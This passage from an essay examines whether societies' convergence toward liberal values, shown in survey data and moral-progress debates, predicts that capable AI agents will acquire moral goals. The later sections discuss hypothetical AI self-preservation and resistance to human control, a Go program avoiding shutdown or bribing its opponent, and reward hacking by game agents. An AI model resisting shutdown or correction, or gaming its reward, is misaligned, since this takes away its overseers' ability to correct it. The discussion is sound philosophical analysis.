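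More educated people tended to give more liberal answers on the four moral subjects everywhere, but the association was stronger in rich countries. Each step up between the three levels of education was associated with a rise of 0.48 points on the ten-point scale in the richest group of countries and 0.15 points in the poorest. But sex, age, education and income together explained on average only about 8 percent of the variation in these answers within a country. Any link between capability and values is therefore much weaker among individuals in the same country than the correlations between national averages suggest.

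### Whether a question means the same everywhere

Comparing countries also requires that their answers reflect the same attitude in the same way. Researchers call this measurement equivalence. Suppose that *v* is a country's true average on some value and *x* is its average in the survey. A simple model is

*x* = *τ* + *λv*.

The number *τ* allows for a general tendency to give higher or lower answers, and *λ* is how strongly answers respond to the underlying value. Two countries' scores are fully comparable only if *τ* and *λ* are the same in both.

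For an index with several questions, researchers can test part of this by checking whether the answers correlate in the same way in each country. If acceptance of divorce is closely related to support for women's equality in Sweden but not in Nigeria, an index that adds them may measure different things in each country. Beugelsdijk and Welzel acknowledge that critics, including Alemán and Woods (2016), have questioned the structure of Inglehart's two dimensions and whether they are comparable across countries.

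They reply that researchers should not expect national patterns to reappear among individuals. A shared culture makes people within a country more alike and countries more different, so values that are closely related across countries may be only weakly related within one. *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (Minkov, Vignoles, Welzel and four others, 2024) develops this defence. It argues that psychologists usually look for a hidden trait that causes a person's answers, while researchers who compare societies build indices from things that occur together and help explain national differences. These things do not need a single common cause, so on this view psychologists' tests are inappropriate for such indices.

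The Human Development Index combines several measures, including schooling and health, and it can be useful even if these two are only weakly related among the people of one country. Similarly, an index of values that predicts which countries become democratic is useful regardless of how its parts are related.

This defence is less helpful for measuring convergence. If *τ* differs between countries but stays constant, it creates a false gap but does not affect how the gap changes. A difference in *λ* is more serious. Suppose that values in A and B both rise by 0.3, but *λ* is 1 in A and 0.5 in B. The survey will record a rise of 0.30 in A and 0.15 in B, and if A was already ahead, the countries will appear to diverge although the true gap has not changed. The direction of change is still correct in both countries as long as *λ* is positive, so findings about a shared direction are more secure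 than findings about distance.

Beugelsdijk and Welzel's trust scale, for example, includes confidence in political parties and the courts, and Vietnam, Uzbekistan and China all score high on it. One of the paper's reviewers asked whether people in countries with little political freedom answer such questions candidly. Beugelsdijk and Welzel checked for response bias and kept these countries in their sample. Such checks can catch unusual patterns of answers, but they cannot show what people would have said if they had no reason to be cautious.

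### Recent reversals and the surveys now under way

The S-shaped curves can only rise, but acceptance of same-sex relations in the United States has recently fallen. In the 2024 General Social Survey, 55 percent of respondents said that such relations are not wrong at all, down from 61 percent in 2021. Some of this drop could come from changes in the survey. NORC's *America's Social Mirror* describes experiments with the layout of questions in 2022 and 2024, a new way of weighting the answers, and falling response rates.

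A separate survey found a similar decline, which makes a purely technical explanation less likely. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who consider gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71 percent in 2022 to 62 percent in May 2026. Support for same-sex marriage fell from 71 to 65 percent. Most of the change was among Republicans, whose moral acceptance of these relations fell 21 points to 35 percent, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

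The decline is small compared with the earlier rise. The share of adults who had no problem with same-sex relations grew from about one third in 1985 to about two thirds in 2024, according to NORC's *Acceptance for Gay and Lesbian People Grows in the US*, which appears to use a different question. Four years of decline do not establish a new long-term trend, but they show that acceptance can fall in a rich country without an economic collapse like the one that followed the end of the Soviet Union. Beugelsdijk and Welzel found another possible reversal. In former communist countries, people born after 1980 were slightly less individualistic than the generation before them.

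Such reversals can narrow the gap between countries without supporting the idea that capable societies arrive at liberal values. If acceptance falls in the United States and stays the same in Pakistan, a study that reports only the gap between the two countries' values would show convergence.

The eighth wave of the World Values Survey is under way and will extend the series. In Britain, the Policy Institute at King's has funding to conduct the next World Values Survey in 2026. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* began fieldwork in its first country in December 2025, and other countries follow during 2026. It keeps the questions from the study's long-running series.

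The most informative results will come from countries that scored near the middle of the scale in the previous wave, such as Hong Kong on homosexuality. If these countries are late starters, their scores should now be rising quickly while the leaders' scores barely move. If they level off far below the leaders, a lower ceiling becomes more likely, although a temporary political reaction could look the same for a wave or two.

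## What caused the shift toward liberal values

More survey waves may settle whether societies' values are converging, but they will not show why those values changed. If Swedes and Canadians became more tolerant because they discovered a moral truth, a machine that reasons well might discover it too. But if they became more tolerant because their trading partners expected it, the trend may not extend to agents without trading partners.

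### Huemer's argument from moral progress

The philosopher Michael Huemer defends the first explanation in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). He is a moral realist, meaning that he thinks some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. Nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in this sense, but most people in history were not. His argument runs roughly as follows:

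1. Over several centuries, societies around the world have become more liberal on many different issues.
2. Biological evolution cannot explain this trend, and cultural explanations leave a large coincidence.
3. If liberalism is true and people have some ability to recognize moral truths, we should expect such a trend.
4. So the trend is evidence that liberalism is true and that people can recognize it.

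The trends in premise 1 cover a much longer period than the surveys. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Most of the world abolished torture over the past four hundred years, and every country has now outlawed slavery. Women began to win the vote in many countries around 1920. By modern standards, no country was a democracy in 1800, but about half were by 2010.

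The world's laws on slavery have converged completely, but Jackson and Medvedev found that countries moved further apart on homosexuality between 1981 and 2022. Huemer could reply that some countries are simply ahead of others, as in the example of equal ceilings, but his argument would still require those gaps to close eventually.

He also struggles to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest some possible examples in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Imprisonment has risen enormously, and factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, now slaughter over 70 billion land animals. They add that modern people judge history by modern values, so the past will look like progress toward the truth whichever way values moved. This does not undermine the trend itself, but it weakens the claim that the trend leads toward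 correct values.

### Evolution, culture and coincidence

Huemer argues that natural selection does not explain the shift toward liberal values. If these values had always helped people reproduce, they should have become common long before recorded history. If they never helped, natural selection can explain only the illiberal values of the past. If they began to help recently, too little time has passed for natural selection to spread them. For example, the United States ended its segregation laws in the 1960s, and nobody thinks that racists then had fewer children than everyone else.

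A better evolutionary explanation is that the same genes make people illiberal when they are poor and insecure and liberal when they are safe. This is close to Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis, with a biological origin added. Huemer sees no reason to believe it, and objects that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure but oppressed everyone else. Inglehart's surveys of birth cohorts do provide one. The aristocrats are still a problem for the idea that security alone is enough to make people liberal, because a landowner whose comfort depends on serfs has a strong motive to keep serfdom.

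Selection may also have favoured such flexibility, according to a theory by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell that Cofnas (2019) describes in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*. On their account, outsiders could bring disease to early humans and compete with them for food, but could also be trading partners or mates, so people who were hostile in dangerous times and friendlier in safe ones would have done well. Cofnas objects that this cannot explain why the treatment of women improved, because men never regarded women as a dangerous outside group.

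Culture can change faster than genes, and most people today oppose slavery because of their culture. Huemer accepts this but asks why the culture changed. Abraham Lincoln freed most American slaves partly to help the Union win a war, but that does not explain why other countries also abolished slavery. Perhaps slavery suited farming better than industry, but other changes, such as women getting the vote and governments giving up torture, would then need separate explanations. Huemer thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated causes had produced changes that all fit one moral outlook.

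He himself attributes the shift to reformers. In any society, some people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of its moral errors. They tend to argue better than defenders of the status quo, and many have more influence than most people because they are writers, professors or leaders. They rarely see the whole truth. John Locke, for example, argued in 1689 that Christians should tolerate other religions, but not atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could go further.

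Huemer can therefore say that slavery ended because it was unjust, without claiming that injustice acts on people's brains. On his account, people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, so people would probably come to see that slavery is unjust. Since people tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust, abolition was likely. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. Huemer compares ethics with mathematics, where people come to know facts even though those facts don't cause anything. However, moral intuitions can't be checked in the way that mathematicians check one another's proofs line by line.

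### Trends that influenced one another

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts a broad liberal trend but thinks Huemer overstates it. He denies that the trend is a coincidence that needs moral facts to explain it. Coincidences are puzzling only when the events are independent, and Hopster argues that the events making up this trend were connected.

The trends influenced one another. Slavery was often a racist practice, so opposition to one encouraged opposition to the other, and American campaigners for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights. Societies also influenced one another. The American Revolution set an example for the French, and India's independence movement inspired others. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 together at the United Nations, after the shared experience of the Second World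 War, rather than arriving at it separately.

Many societies also came to face similar conditions. They grew richer and healthier, industrialized, and had to deal regularly with people of other ethnic groups. If moral norms help people cooperate, as many philosophers think, societies with similar problems will often adopt similar norms. Hopster adds that the experience of Nazi rule turned many Europeans against racism and political violence.

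Huemer argues that moral reasoning needs moral intuitions. Suppose people believe they should respect the interests of everyone in their own tribe. To extend this respect to outsiders, they must accept that the two groups do not differ in any morally relevant way, and they cannot learn this from logic alone. Hopster answers that people dislike inconsistency. A dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat can look for a relevant difference between the two, and if she finds none, she will feel pressure to change one of her views, even if she has no access to moral facts.

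Hopster concedes that consistency does not favour liberal values in particular. Someone can also become consistent by caring about fewer people, and societies have sometimes done so. Consistency reasoning therefore explains why people keep revising their morals, but the direction of those revisions depends on their existing attitudes, on events and on who takes part in moral debate. Hopster expects values to change most when excluded groups join the debate, and he thinks changing attitudes to slavery, racism and sexism fit this pattern.

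A moral realist can accept all of these causes and add moral truth to the list. Hopster replies that moral truth explains nothing further, so a historian should leave it out. This makes the trend poor evidence for moral realism, but it gives no reason to think realism is false.

### Slavery and wage labour

Abolition is the hardest case for Huemer's critics because it looks so much like the discovery of a moral truth. Hopster objects that people had argued against slavery long before the campaign against it gained momentum, so if recognizing its injustice had been enough, the earlier arguments should have worked. Drawing on historical research, he argues that people first needed a competitive alternative to forced labour. As the market economy spread, employers could hire workers for wages, and campaigners could argue that slavery was unnecessary as well as cruel.

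The historian Eric Williams gave economic interests a larger role. OER Project's *Why Was Slavery Abolished?* summarizes his view as being that slavery ended only when abolition made economic sense for some people. Many business owners were competing for power with landowning nobles, and abolition would weaken the nobles who made their money from slave plantations. John Stuart Mill, who lived through the period, instead credited the spread of moral convictions.

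Moral ideas may also have helped the new economy. The historian David Brion Davis argued that the campaign against slavery indirectly made wage labour and early capitalism look legitimate. Sinha writes in *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism* that debates over this claim still influence the study of abolition. If Davis was right, the rise of wage labour was partly a result of the moral campaign, so a simple correlation between the two would exaggerate the effect of economics on morals.

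Politics also mattered. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown argues that the American Revolution created the conditions for Britain's antislavery movement. During the 1770s, Americans and Britons blamed each other for slavery, which turned it into a political issue. No one would have predicted this from cheap labour or better moral insight.

The most plausible account is that people objected on moral grounds and wage labour offered an affordable alternative. Wage labour helps explain why the objection succeeded when it did, but not why anyone objected.

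### Self-interest, empathy and the return to equality

Cofnas argues that liberal values spread because most people benefit from them and because living in a safer society makes people more empathetic. This is a debunking explanation, meaning that it explains why people hold a moral belief without assuming the belief is true.

His history begins with early human groups in which a dominant male ruled by force, as in chimpanzee societies. A couple of hundred thousand years ago, the other men joined together, overthrew these rulers and prevented new ones from emerging. Farming later led to larger populations, which needed leaders, and hierarchical states conquered or absorbed their more equal neighbours. Since then, ordinary people have resisted hierarchy whenever they could. The modern trend is therefore partly a return to the equality that existed before farming.

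The main evidence comes from nomadic foragers whom anthropologists studied in the twentieth century. According to Cofnas, no recorded group lets one adult man give direct orders to another, and all require hunters to share meat. Any inference from these groups to the distant past is speculative. Their equality was also limited, since women usually had less political influence than men and relations with neighbouring groups could be extremely violent. In one survey of such societies, war caused between 8 and 59 percent of male deaths.

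Self-interest can spread liberal demands from one group to the next. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the new state constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. In France, Olympe de Gouges wrote a declaration of the rights of woman in response to the revolutionaries' declaration of the rights of man. Cofnas asks why, if the earlier revolutionaries had discovered a moral truth, they did not extend the same rights to everyone. Huemer can answer that reformers see only part of the truth, as Locke did.

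Some of the decline in violence may have causes other than new values. The American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, and Cofnas doubts that anyone would attribute this to stronger moral objections to murder. Even in very violent societies, people may want peace but attack first because they fear the other side will. A strong government can remove that fear. Cofnas thinks people who seldom see violence then become more sensitive to it, which leads them to reject practices such as public executions.

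Cofnas's account also fits the limits of the trend. Most societies now accept, at least in principle, that all their own citizens are equal, but none treats foreigners as equals. The United States spends less than 1 percent of its federal budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey 57 percent of likely voters thought that was too much. We would expect this from self-interested people, because their fellow citizens can vote, strike and rebel, and most foreigners cannot. Concern for animals is harder to explain by self-interest, since animals cannot campaign for themselves, so empathy has to explain it.

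Huemer's side can reply that empathy is how people detect moral truths. Cofnas answers that natural selection produced empathy because it helped our ancestors raise children and exchange favours. He says defenders of moral truth must show why such a feeling would also be accurate.

Cofnas does not claim to have refuted realism. If *T* is the liberal trend, the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

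P(*T* | liberal values are true) / P(*T* | there are no moral truths).

Huemer thinks the trend toward liberal values is strong evidence for moral truths because it would be surprising without them. If self-interest and empathy make the trend about equally likely whether or not moral truths exist, it supports neither side.

### If morality is enlightened self-interest

In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, Arvan (2021) agrees that Cofnas undermines Huemer's argument, but only for one kind of moral realism. Huemer believes in moral facts that do not depend on what anyone wants. An older tradition, which includes Thomas Hobbes, holds that moral facts are facts about how a rational agent can best achieve its own ends. If that is correct, people who adopt liberal values because those values serve their long-term interests are responding to the moral facts.

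In David Gauthier's version of the argument, which Arvan discusses, people compete for scarce goods and can all gain by cooperating, but unregulated markets also cause harms such as pollution. A rational person will therefore want an agreement that limits everyone's behaviour, and others will freely accept one only if it treats them fairly. Arvan's own version starts from uncertainty about one's future. People who lie, steal or kill often bring disaster on themselves, and nobody knows what situation they will later be in, so it is prudent to avoid such acts and to balance one's own interests fairly with those of others.

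These theories predict both a trend toward liberal values and how it should come about, so historians could in principle test them. Arvan considers this an advantage over Huemer's realism. But he admits that some kings, tyrants and slaveholders benefit from illiberal societies throughout their lives. He claims that such societies tend to be unstable over generations, because the people they oppress eventually rebel.

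How much this protects the weak depends on how dangerous they are. Suppose that a ruler gains 10 a year by exploiting his subjects and 6 by cooperating with them as equals, and that a revolt would cost him 50. If *p* is the yearly chance of revolt under exploitation, exploitation pays when

10 − 50*p* > 6,

that is, when *p* is below 8 percent. A ruler who faces a 20 percent chance of revolt has good reason to become more liberal, but one whose police reduce that chance to 1 percent does not. In this example, greater capability removes the reason for liberal treatment. Arvan defines rational self-interest in terms of whatever ends an agent happens to have, so what it requires can differ from one agent to another.

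### Galton's problem

Anthropologists have long known that counting societies can mislead, because societies that copy or coerce one another are not independent cases. Researchers now call this Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton. When Edward Tylor compared marriage customs across several hundred societies in the late 1880s, Galton asked how many of them had copied their customs from a common source. Kelly's warning about neighbouring countries is related, but even distant societies may not be independent, because an empire can impose the same law on opposite sides of the world.

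Moorhouse and MacAskill use the Mormon Church to show how pressure to conform outwardly can eventually change what people believe. The Church endorsed polygamy for much of the nineteenth century, until the United States government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that the Church should prohibit plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A researcher who assumed that Mormons and other Americans had rejected polygamy independently would be counting the same decision twice.

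Slavery raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Britain and the United States passed laws against the slave trade in 1807, and over the following decades the other European empires were, in the words of Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*, "cajoled or coerced" into doing the same. Huemer charts the dates of abolition in 49 countries. Suppose moral truth played no part and each country had an even chance of turning against slavery. If all 49 decided independently, the chance that all of them would turn against it is 1 in 2⁴⁹, or about one in 560 trillion. If one country decided and the rest followed, the chance is one in two. If they decided as five independent groups, it is one in 32.

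Copying does not always count against Huemer. He expects societies to converge once they encounter a better theory and the evidence for it, just as astronomers in Egypt and Japan now agree about the age of the Earth. A country's original decision to abolish slavery fits his account well if its people found the arguments convincing, but not if it acted because British warships were stopping its slave traders. Cases are often hard to classify because countries had both reasons.

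The foragers Cofnas cites are better evidence of independent moral change, because groups in the Amazon and the Australian outback had little chance to copy one another, though they may have inherited some norms from common ancestors. These societies had the simplest technology of any in the debate, yet they were more equal, at least among men, than the farming states that replaced them. So the most independent cases give little support to the idea that greater capability brings liberal values.

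### A lucky wave, an industrial economy or pressure to conform

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest three explanations of the modern trend toward liberal values that do not involve moral truth. One is that there has been a single large wave of liberal values, which happened to win. They write that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialized first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. This explanation extends MacAskill's view that abolition could have failed. It fits the evidence of copying, but it does not easily explain why countries with similar wealth had similar values in every round of surveys. Its defenders could say that rich countries had more contact with the places where the wave began.

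Liberal values may instead suit an industrial or post-industrial economy, perhaps because societies that hold them grow faster. This would explain the link with wealth, and it fits Ruck and colleagues' finding that tolerance predicted later income. But an advantage in one kind of economy may disappear in another. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to leave human labour without economic value. A government might then no longer need educated citizens with ideas of their own.

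The remaining possibility is that globalization rewards conformity, because countries with similar values trade more easily and are less likely to fight. Many dictatorships now hold elections and call themselves democracies, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago. The surveys give this explanation less support. If contact with the rest of the world pushed people to conform, more globalized countries should have values closer to the world median, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant relationship between a country's globalization and its distance from that median.

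These explanations can all be partly true. The American Revolution may have helped start the shift toward liberal values, industry may have helped those values succeed, and British pressure certainly spread them. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, under any of these explanations, past moral progress doesn't lead us to expect more of it.

### An agent without human needs or partners

Imagine an agent that plans far better than any human but lacks human interests, such as avoiding hunger and pain. It feels no empathy, and it has no trading partners whose goodwill it needs. The explanations predict different things about its values:

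| What caused the liberal trend | Prediction for this agent |
|---|---|
| Recognition of moral truths (Huemer) | It moves toward liberal values, provided that its reasoning extends to ethics and that moral beliefs motivate it |
| Shared problems and consistency (Hopster) | It may make its goals more consistent, but they stay close to where they began |
| A cheap alternative to slavery | It gives up a harmful practice only if it already objects to the harm or if the alternative serves its goals better |
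| Human self-interest and empathy (Cofnas) | It has no tendency to care about others' freedom |
| Enlightened self-interest (Arvan) | It treats others fairly only while they can help or harm it |
| One contingent wave | Its values depend on who or what shaped it, however capable it is |
| Fit with an industrial economy | It adopts liberal values only if they help it succeed in its own circumstances |
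| Pressure to conform | It has no reason to conform unless others can punish it |

Only Huemer's explanation predicts that greater capability alone would lead this agent to liberal values. The causes with the best historical support, such as self-interest, copying and economic change, all depend on circumstances the agent does not share, so step 3 of the argument from history is much weaker.

The agent would still have some interests of its own. The instrumental goals Bostrom describes include self-preservation and keeping one's current final goals, so the agent might resist human control much as foragers resisted a dominant male. But someone can want freedom for themselves and still deny it to others. Many American colonists who fought Britain in the name of liberty owned slaves.

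## Whether a pattern among societies tells us about AI agents

An agent with no human needs and no trading partners is an extreme case. Today's AI systems learn from human writing, work with people and can discuss ethics at length, so they may resemble human societies more than that imaginary agent does. Some philosophers think that any agent that reasons well enough will question its goals, whatever its needs. If they are right, step 3 of the argument from history could hold even though most of the historical causes are specific to humans.

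### Reasoning about goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, which also includes the ability to consider whether the goal is the right one. They illustrate this with a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep working out which battles matter and may lose one to win the war. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, but doubt that it holds for anything intelligent enough to escape human control.

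To show why, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about such a machine expect it to realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would have these thoughts but never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. If it can look beyond the board for ways to win, they see no principled reason it could not also examine the goal of winning.

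A defender of orthogonality can argue that avoiding being turned off helps the machine win, while doubting the importance of Go does not, so a machine whose only goal is to win has no use for the doubt, even if it can have it. Müller and Cannon's main evidence that it might act on such a doubt is that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and behave accordingly. This shows that an intelligent agent can do so. But the evidence comes from a single species, so their argument relies on the same inference from humans to AI systems as the argument from history.

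### Intelligence and moral learning

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that the abilities to learn about the world and to notice what matters morally may have a common root. An infant depends on other people, so she has to learn to predict them, which she does by modeling what they want and believe. The same models help her judge how people treat one another. By age three or four, children question adults' rules that they think are unfair or harmful. If moral sensitivity grows out of general learning, it would be hard to remove from a highly intelligent machine without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

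Railton finds some support for this in research on psychopaths, who tend to have problems with attention and impulse control and are poor at foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves and others. People with Machiavellian personalities are a harder case, because they can be intelligent and do well by exploiting others. Railton replies that exploiting a community that gathers knowledge takes different abilities from building one. For example, self-driving cars that pool their data will learn to drive safely much sooner than cars that each use their data to gain an advantage over the rest.

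Much of this does not depend on human biology, since any group of agents can gain from cooperation. But the cars could share data while each still had only the goal of getting its own passenger home. Railton's argument therefore supports convergence on cooperative behaviour more than on final goals. He also thinks superintelligent machines should see that humans are worth more to them as partners than as servants, but that holds only while humans have something to contribute.

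### Moral truths and goals that point to facts

Some moral realists go further and argue that a superintelligent machine should be able to learn moral truths, because it would have to learn truths of mathematics and logic, which nobody can observe either. In a well-known example of Bostrom's, a machine's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. These realists claim that such a machine, if fully rational, would change its goal once it understood that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

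These realists use a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that a goal can be irrational. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will feel as bad as it would on any other day. Many people think he is irrational.

However, the man has no false beliefs and may reason consistently, so greater intelligence would not necessarily correct his goals. A realist can therefore think that some goals are irrational and still doubt that intelligence corrects them. Reasoning can remove contradictions from a set of values, but there may be many consistent sets, only one of which is true. The set an agent reaches would then be path-dependent, because it would depend on the values the agent started with.

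A more modest argument concerns goals that nobody has fully specified. An AI system that wants to make paperclips has little to find out about its goal, but one that wants to improve human wellbeing has to investigate what wellbeing is. Suppose someone tells a system to maximize humanity's long-term productivity, and it considers forced labour. If it learns that coerced workers invent little and that coercive societies tend to be unstable, it will reject the idea. Two systems with this goal could come to favour the same policies by learning the same facts, and more capable systems would agree more closely.

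This kind of convergence is compatible with orthogonality, because neither system changes its final goal. It also requires the two goals to be about the same thing from the start. A system whose goal is to maximize one company's profits will investigate profits. And if forced labour had turned out to be productive, the same inquiry would have supported using it.

### Knowing what is right without wanting it

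Dung grants in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence might be better than any human at moral reasoning and write excellent papers on ethics. But the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and moral knowledge is not a final goal. Suppose the paperclip machine expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it adopts a moral one. It will choose by comparing these numbers, and learning that the moral goal is correct changes neither of them. The machine can reconsider its goal but has no motive to replace it, except in unusual situations where adopting a new goal would lead to more paperclips.

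Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. If there are moral truths, as moral realists hold, and a superintelligence would know them, internalism seems to imply that it would want to act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 percent towards internalism.

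Dung replies that internalism concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. An ethics professor might give excellent advice but never feel any pull to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they say that the professor is not really making moral judgements. In the same way, a machine could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. An internalist would conclude that the machine had not meant what it said, but it would be just as dangerous.

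People do seem to revise their final goals, so Dung needs to explain why AI systems would not. He replies that the true final goals of humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise either. If only basic drives are final goals, then attitudes to divorce or obedience are not, and the surveys used in the argument from history did not measure what step 4 is about. Dung also suggests that humans and AI systems may differ because training can fix an AI system's goals independently of its reasoning.

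Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, question whether a rational agent has to protect its goals. Rationality in the narrow sense requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. They argue that a machine that gives up its goal of making paperclips has not failed to take a means to any of its goals, because it no longer has the goal that the change harmed. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper objected that the dangerous machines are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Someone with that attitude would refuse a drug that made him want to kill, because he cares now about his possible victims. Even if Southan and colleagues are right that goals are less stable, their argument gives no reason to expect goals to move toward morality.

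Dung's defence shows how a capable agent could keep a bad goal, but not how often capable agents would have one. On that question, he looks at reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers define. Developers can train a system to collect almost any reward very well. Some video game programs have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points, although it was a senseless way to play. Dung leaves open whether a system could also learn a wide range of real-world tasks under almost any reward. If only certain rewards can produce broad ability, capable systems will tend to have certain goals, and the strong reading of orthogonality is false for them.

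In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that broad intelligence needs a rich set of values. A chess player who considered every sequence of 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves per turn, would face 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possibilities. The real world offers far more. An intelligent agent therefore has to notice what is relevant and ignore the rest, and Heylighen thinks its values let it do so. On this view, a machine that cared only about paperclips would be too inflexible to take over the world.

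The calculation shows that a capable agent needs a good sense of relevance, but not that this sense has to be humane. Chess programs search selectively and beat every human, yet they judge positions only by the chance of winning. Heylighen would answer that chess is a tiny, closed world, so Dung's question about broad ability remains open.

### Where the analogy with societies breaks down

The studies of societies measure capability by income, schooling and technology, none of which is the same as intelligence. A country can double its income by finding oil without anyone in it learning to reason better. If wealth changed people's values through something other than better reasoning, the trend is not evidence of how better reasoning affects values, which weakens the inference to AI.

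Evidence about intelligent individuals would be more relevant than evidence about societies. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria. But many of those who left, including Albert Einstein, were Jewish and in danger, so their departure is poor evidence that intellect gave them moral insight. In the surveys, education also explained little of the disagreement within a country about moral questions.

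Human biology is another reason for caution. Let *b* stand for the needs and feelings that nearly all humans share. A society's values then depend on

*v* = *f*(*c*, *h*, *b*),

where *c* is its present conditions and *h* its history, as before. Since *b* is practically the same in every country, no number of national surveys can show what happens to *v* when *b* changes. Heylighen argues that it changes a great deal in AI systems. Natural selection gave animals pain, fear, hunger and the urge to compete for resources because these helped them survive, whereas an AI system does not have to keep itself alive. This weakens the inference too, although it also removes some of the human motives for cruelty and domination.

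Language models may regain part of *b* from their training text. They learn by predicting human writing, and Heylighen argues that they absorb its values along with its facts. Such a model would not propose human bodies as raw material if asked to design an efficient paperclip factory, because hardly anything in its training makes that a plausible next step. This makes language models more like human societies than other machines are. But a model that predicts text well can also continue propaganda or a murderer's confession in a novel, so the values it acts on depend partly on later training and on the task. Models that share values because they learned from the same books and websites are also not independent cases, just as countries that copied one another's laws are not.

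In Inglehart's theory, security changes people's priorities by relieving fears such as the fear of hunger. If an AI system has never had such fears, giving it more resources need not change its priorities. This counts strongly against extending Inglehart's explanation to AI.

A related argument is that wealth makes agents more generous. Suppose a woman values an extra dollar spent on herself at 1/*s*, where *s* is the number of dollars she already spends on herself, and values every dollar spent on others at one millionth. She will spend the first million dollars on herself and give away the rest. With two million she gives away half, and with a billion she gives away 99.9 percent.

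In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill accept the logic but point out that selfish desires need not level off, since someone might want ever more galaxies or ever more shrines to themselves. They also estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth but give away about $50 billion, roughly 6 percent of that. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, adds that people's declining interest in extra wealth is a contingent fact about modern human psychology. It does not apply to the paperclip machine, which values the billionth paperclip as much as the first.

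Societies also change largely because new generations replace old ones. The closest parallel in AI is a developer training a new model to replace the last. A Swede born in 1990 may be more liberal than one born in 1930 although neither ever revised a final goal. Likewise, a new model may have different goals from its predecessor without either model revising its goals. If successive models come to share goals, the most likely reasons are that their developers wanted similar things and used similar data, rather than that individual agents revised their goals.

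Many Europeans changed their minds about homosexuality as adults, which is some evidence that existing agents can revise their attitudes. But societies also change as younger generations replace older ones, and that kind of change could stop among AI systems because, as Assadi notes, they need not age or die.

Finally, a society's average is not the goal of any agent. A country can score 0.5 on a scale of values because half its people score 0 and the other half score 1. Governments and companies are more like single agents, but Railton observes that their goals can differ from those of their members. A population may therefore become more tolerant while its government does not. An average can also improve while a few individuals remain just as dangerous, which matters if a single powerful AI system could do great harm. These problems would weaken the inference from societies to AI agents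 even if the survey results showed complete convergence.

### Agreement that may not last

People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement is weak evidence that people share final goals, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. For example, hedonists think pleasure makes a life go well, while others think getting what one wants does. Both recommend good health, although neither values it for its own sake.

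With much more advanced technology, the two theories would recommend different things, and their supporters would disagree more as they got better at getting exactly what they valued. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might become a state of uniform bliss in which a person hardly wants anything. Someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying one's wishes would see little value in it.

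Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, whichever way they went, but this is no reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles. If their paths differ by only 10 degrees, they are about 1.7 metres apart after ten metres and more than 17 miles apart after a hundred miles. On this view, the surveys cover an early stage of moral reflection, when poverty and disease still gave everyone much the same improvements to make.

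The comparison assumes that nothing leads the walkers to the same place. If there are moral truths that people can recognize and want to act on, the walkers are more like people looking for the same town. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that moral realism makes agreement more likely, but they expect the true morality to seem alien to most people, who might learn it and not care, or avoid learning it in case it changed what they wanted.

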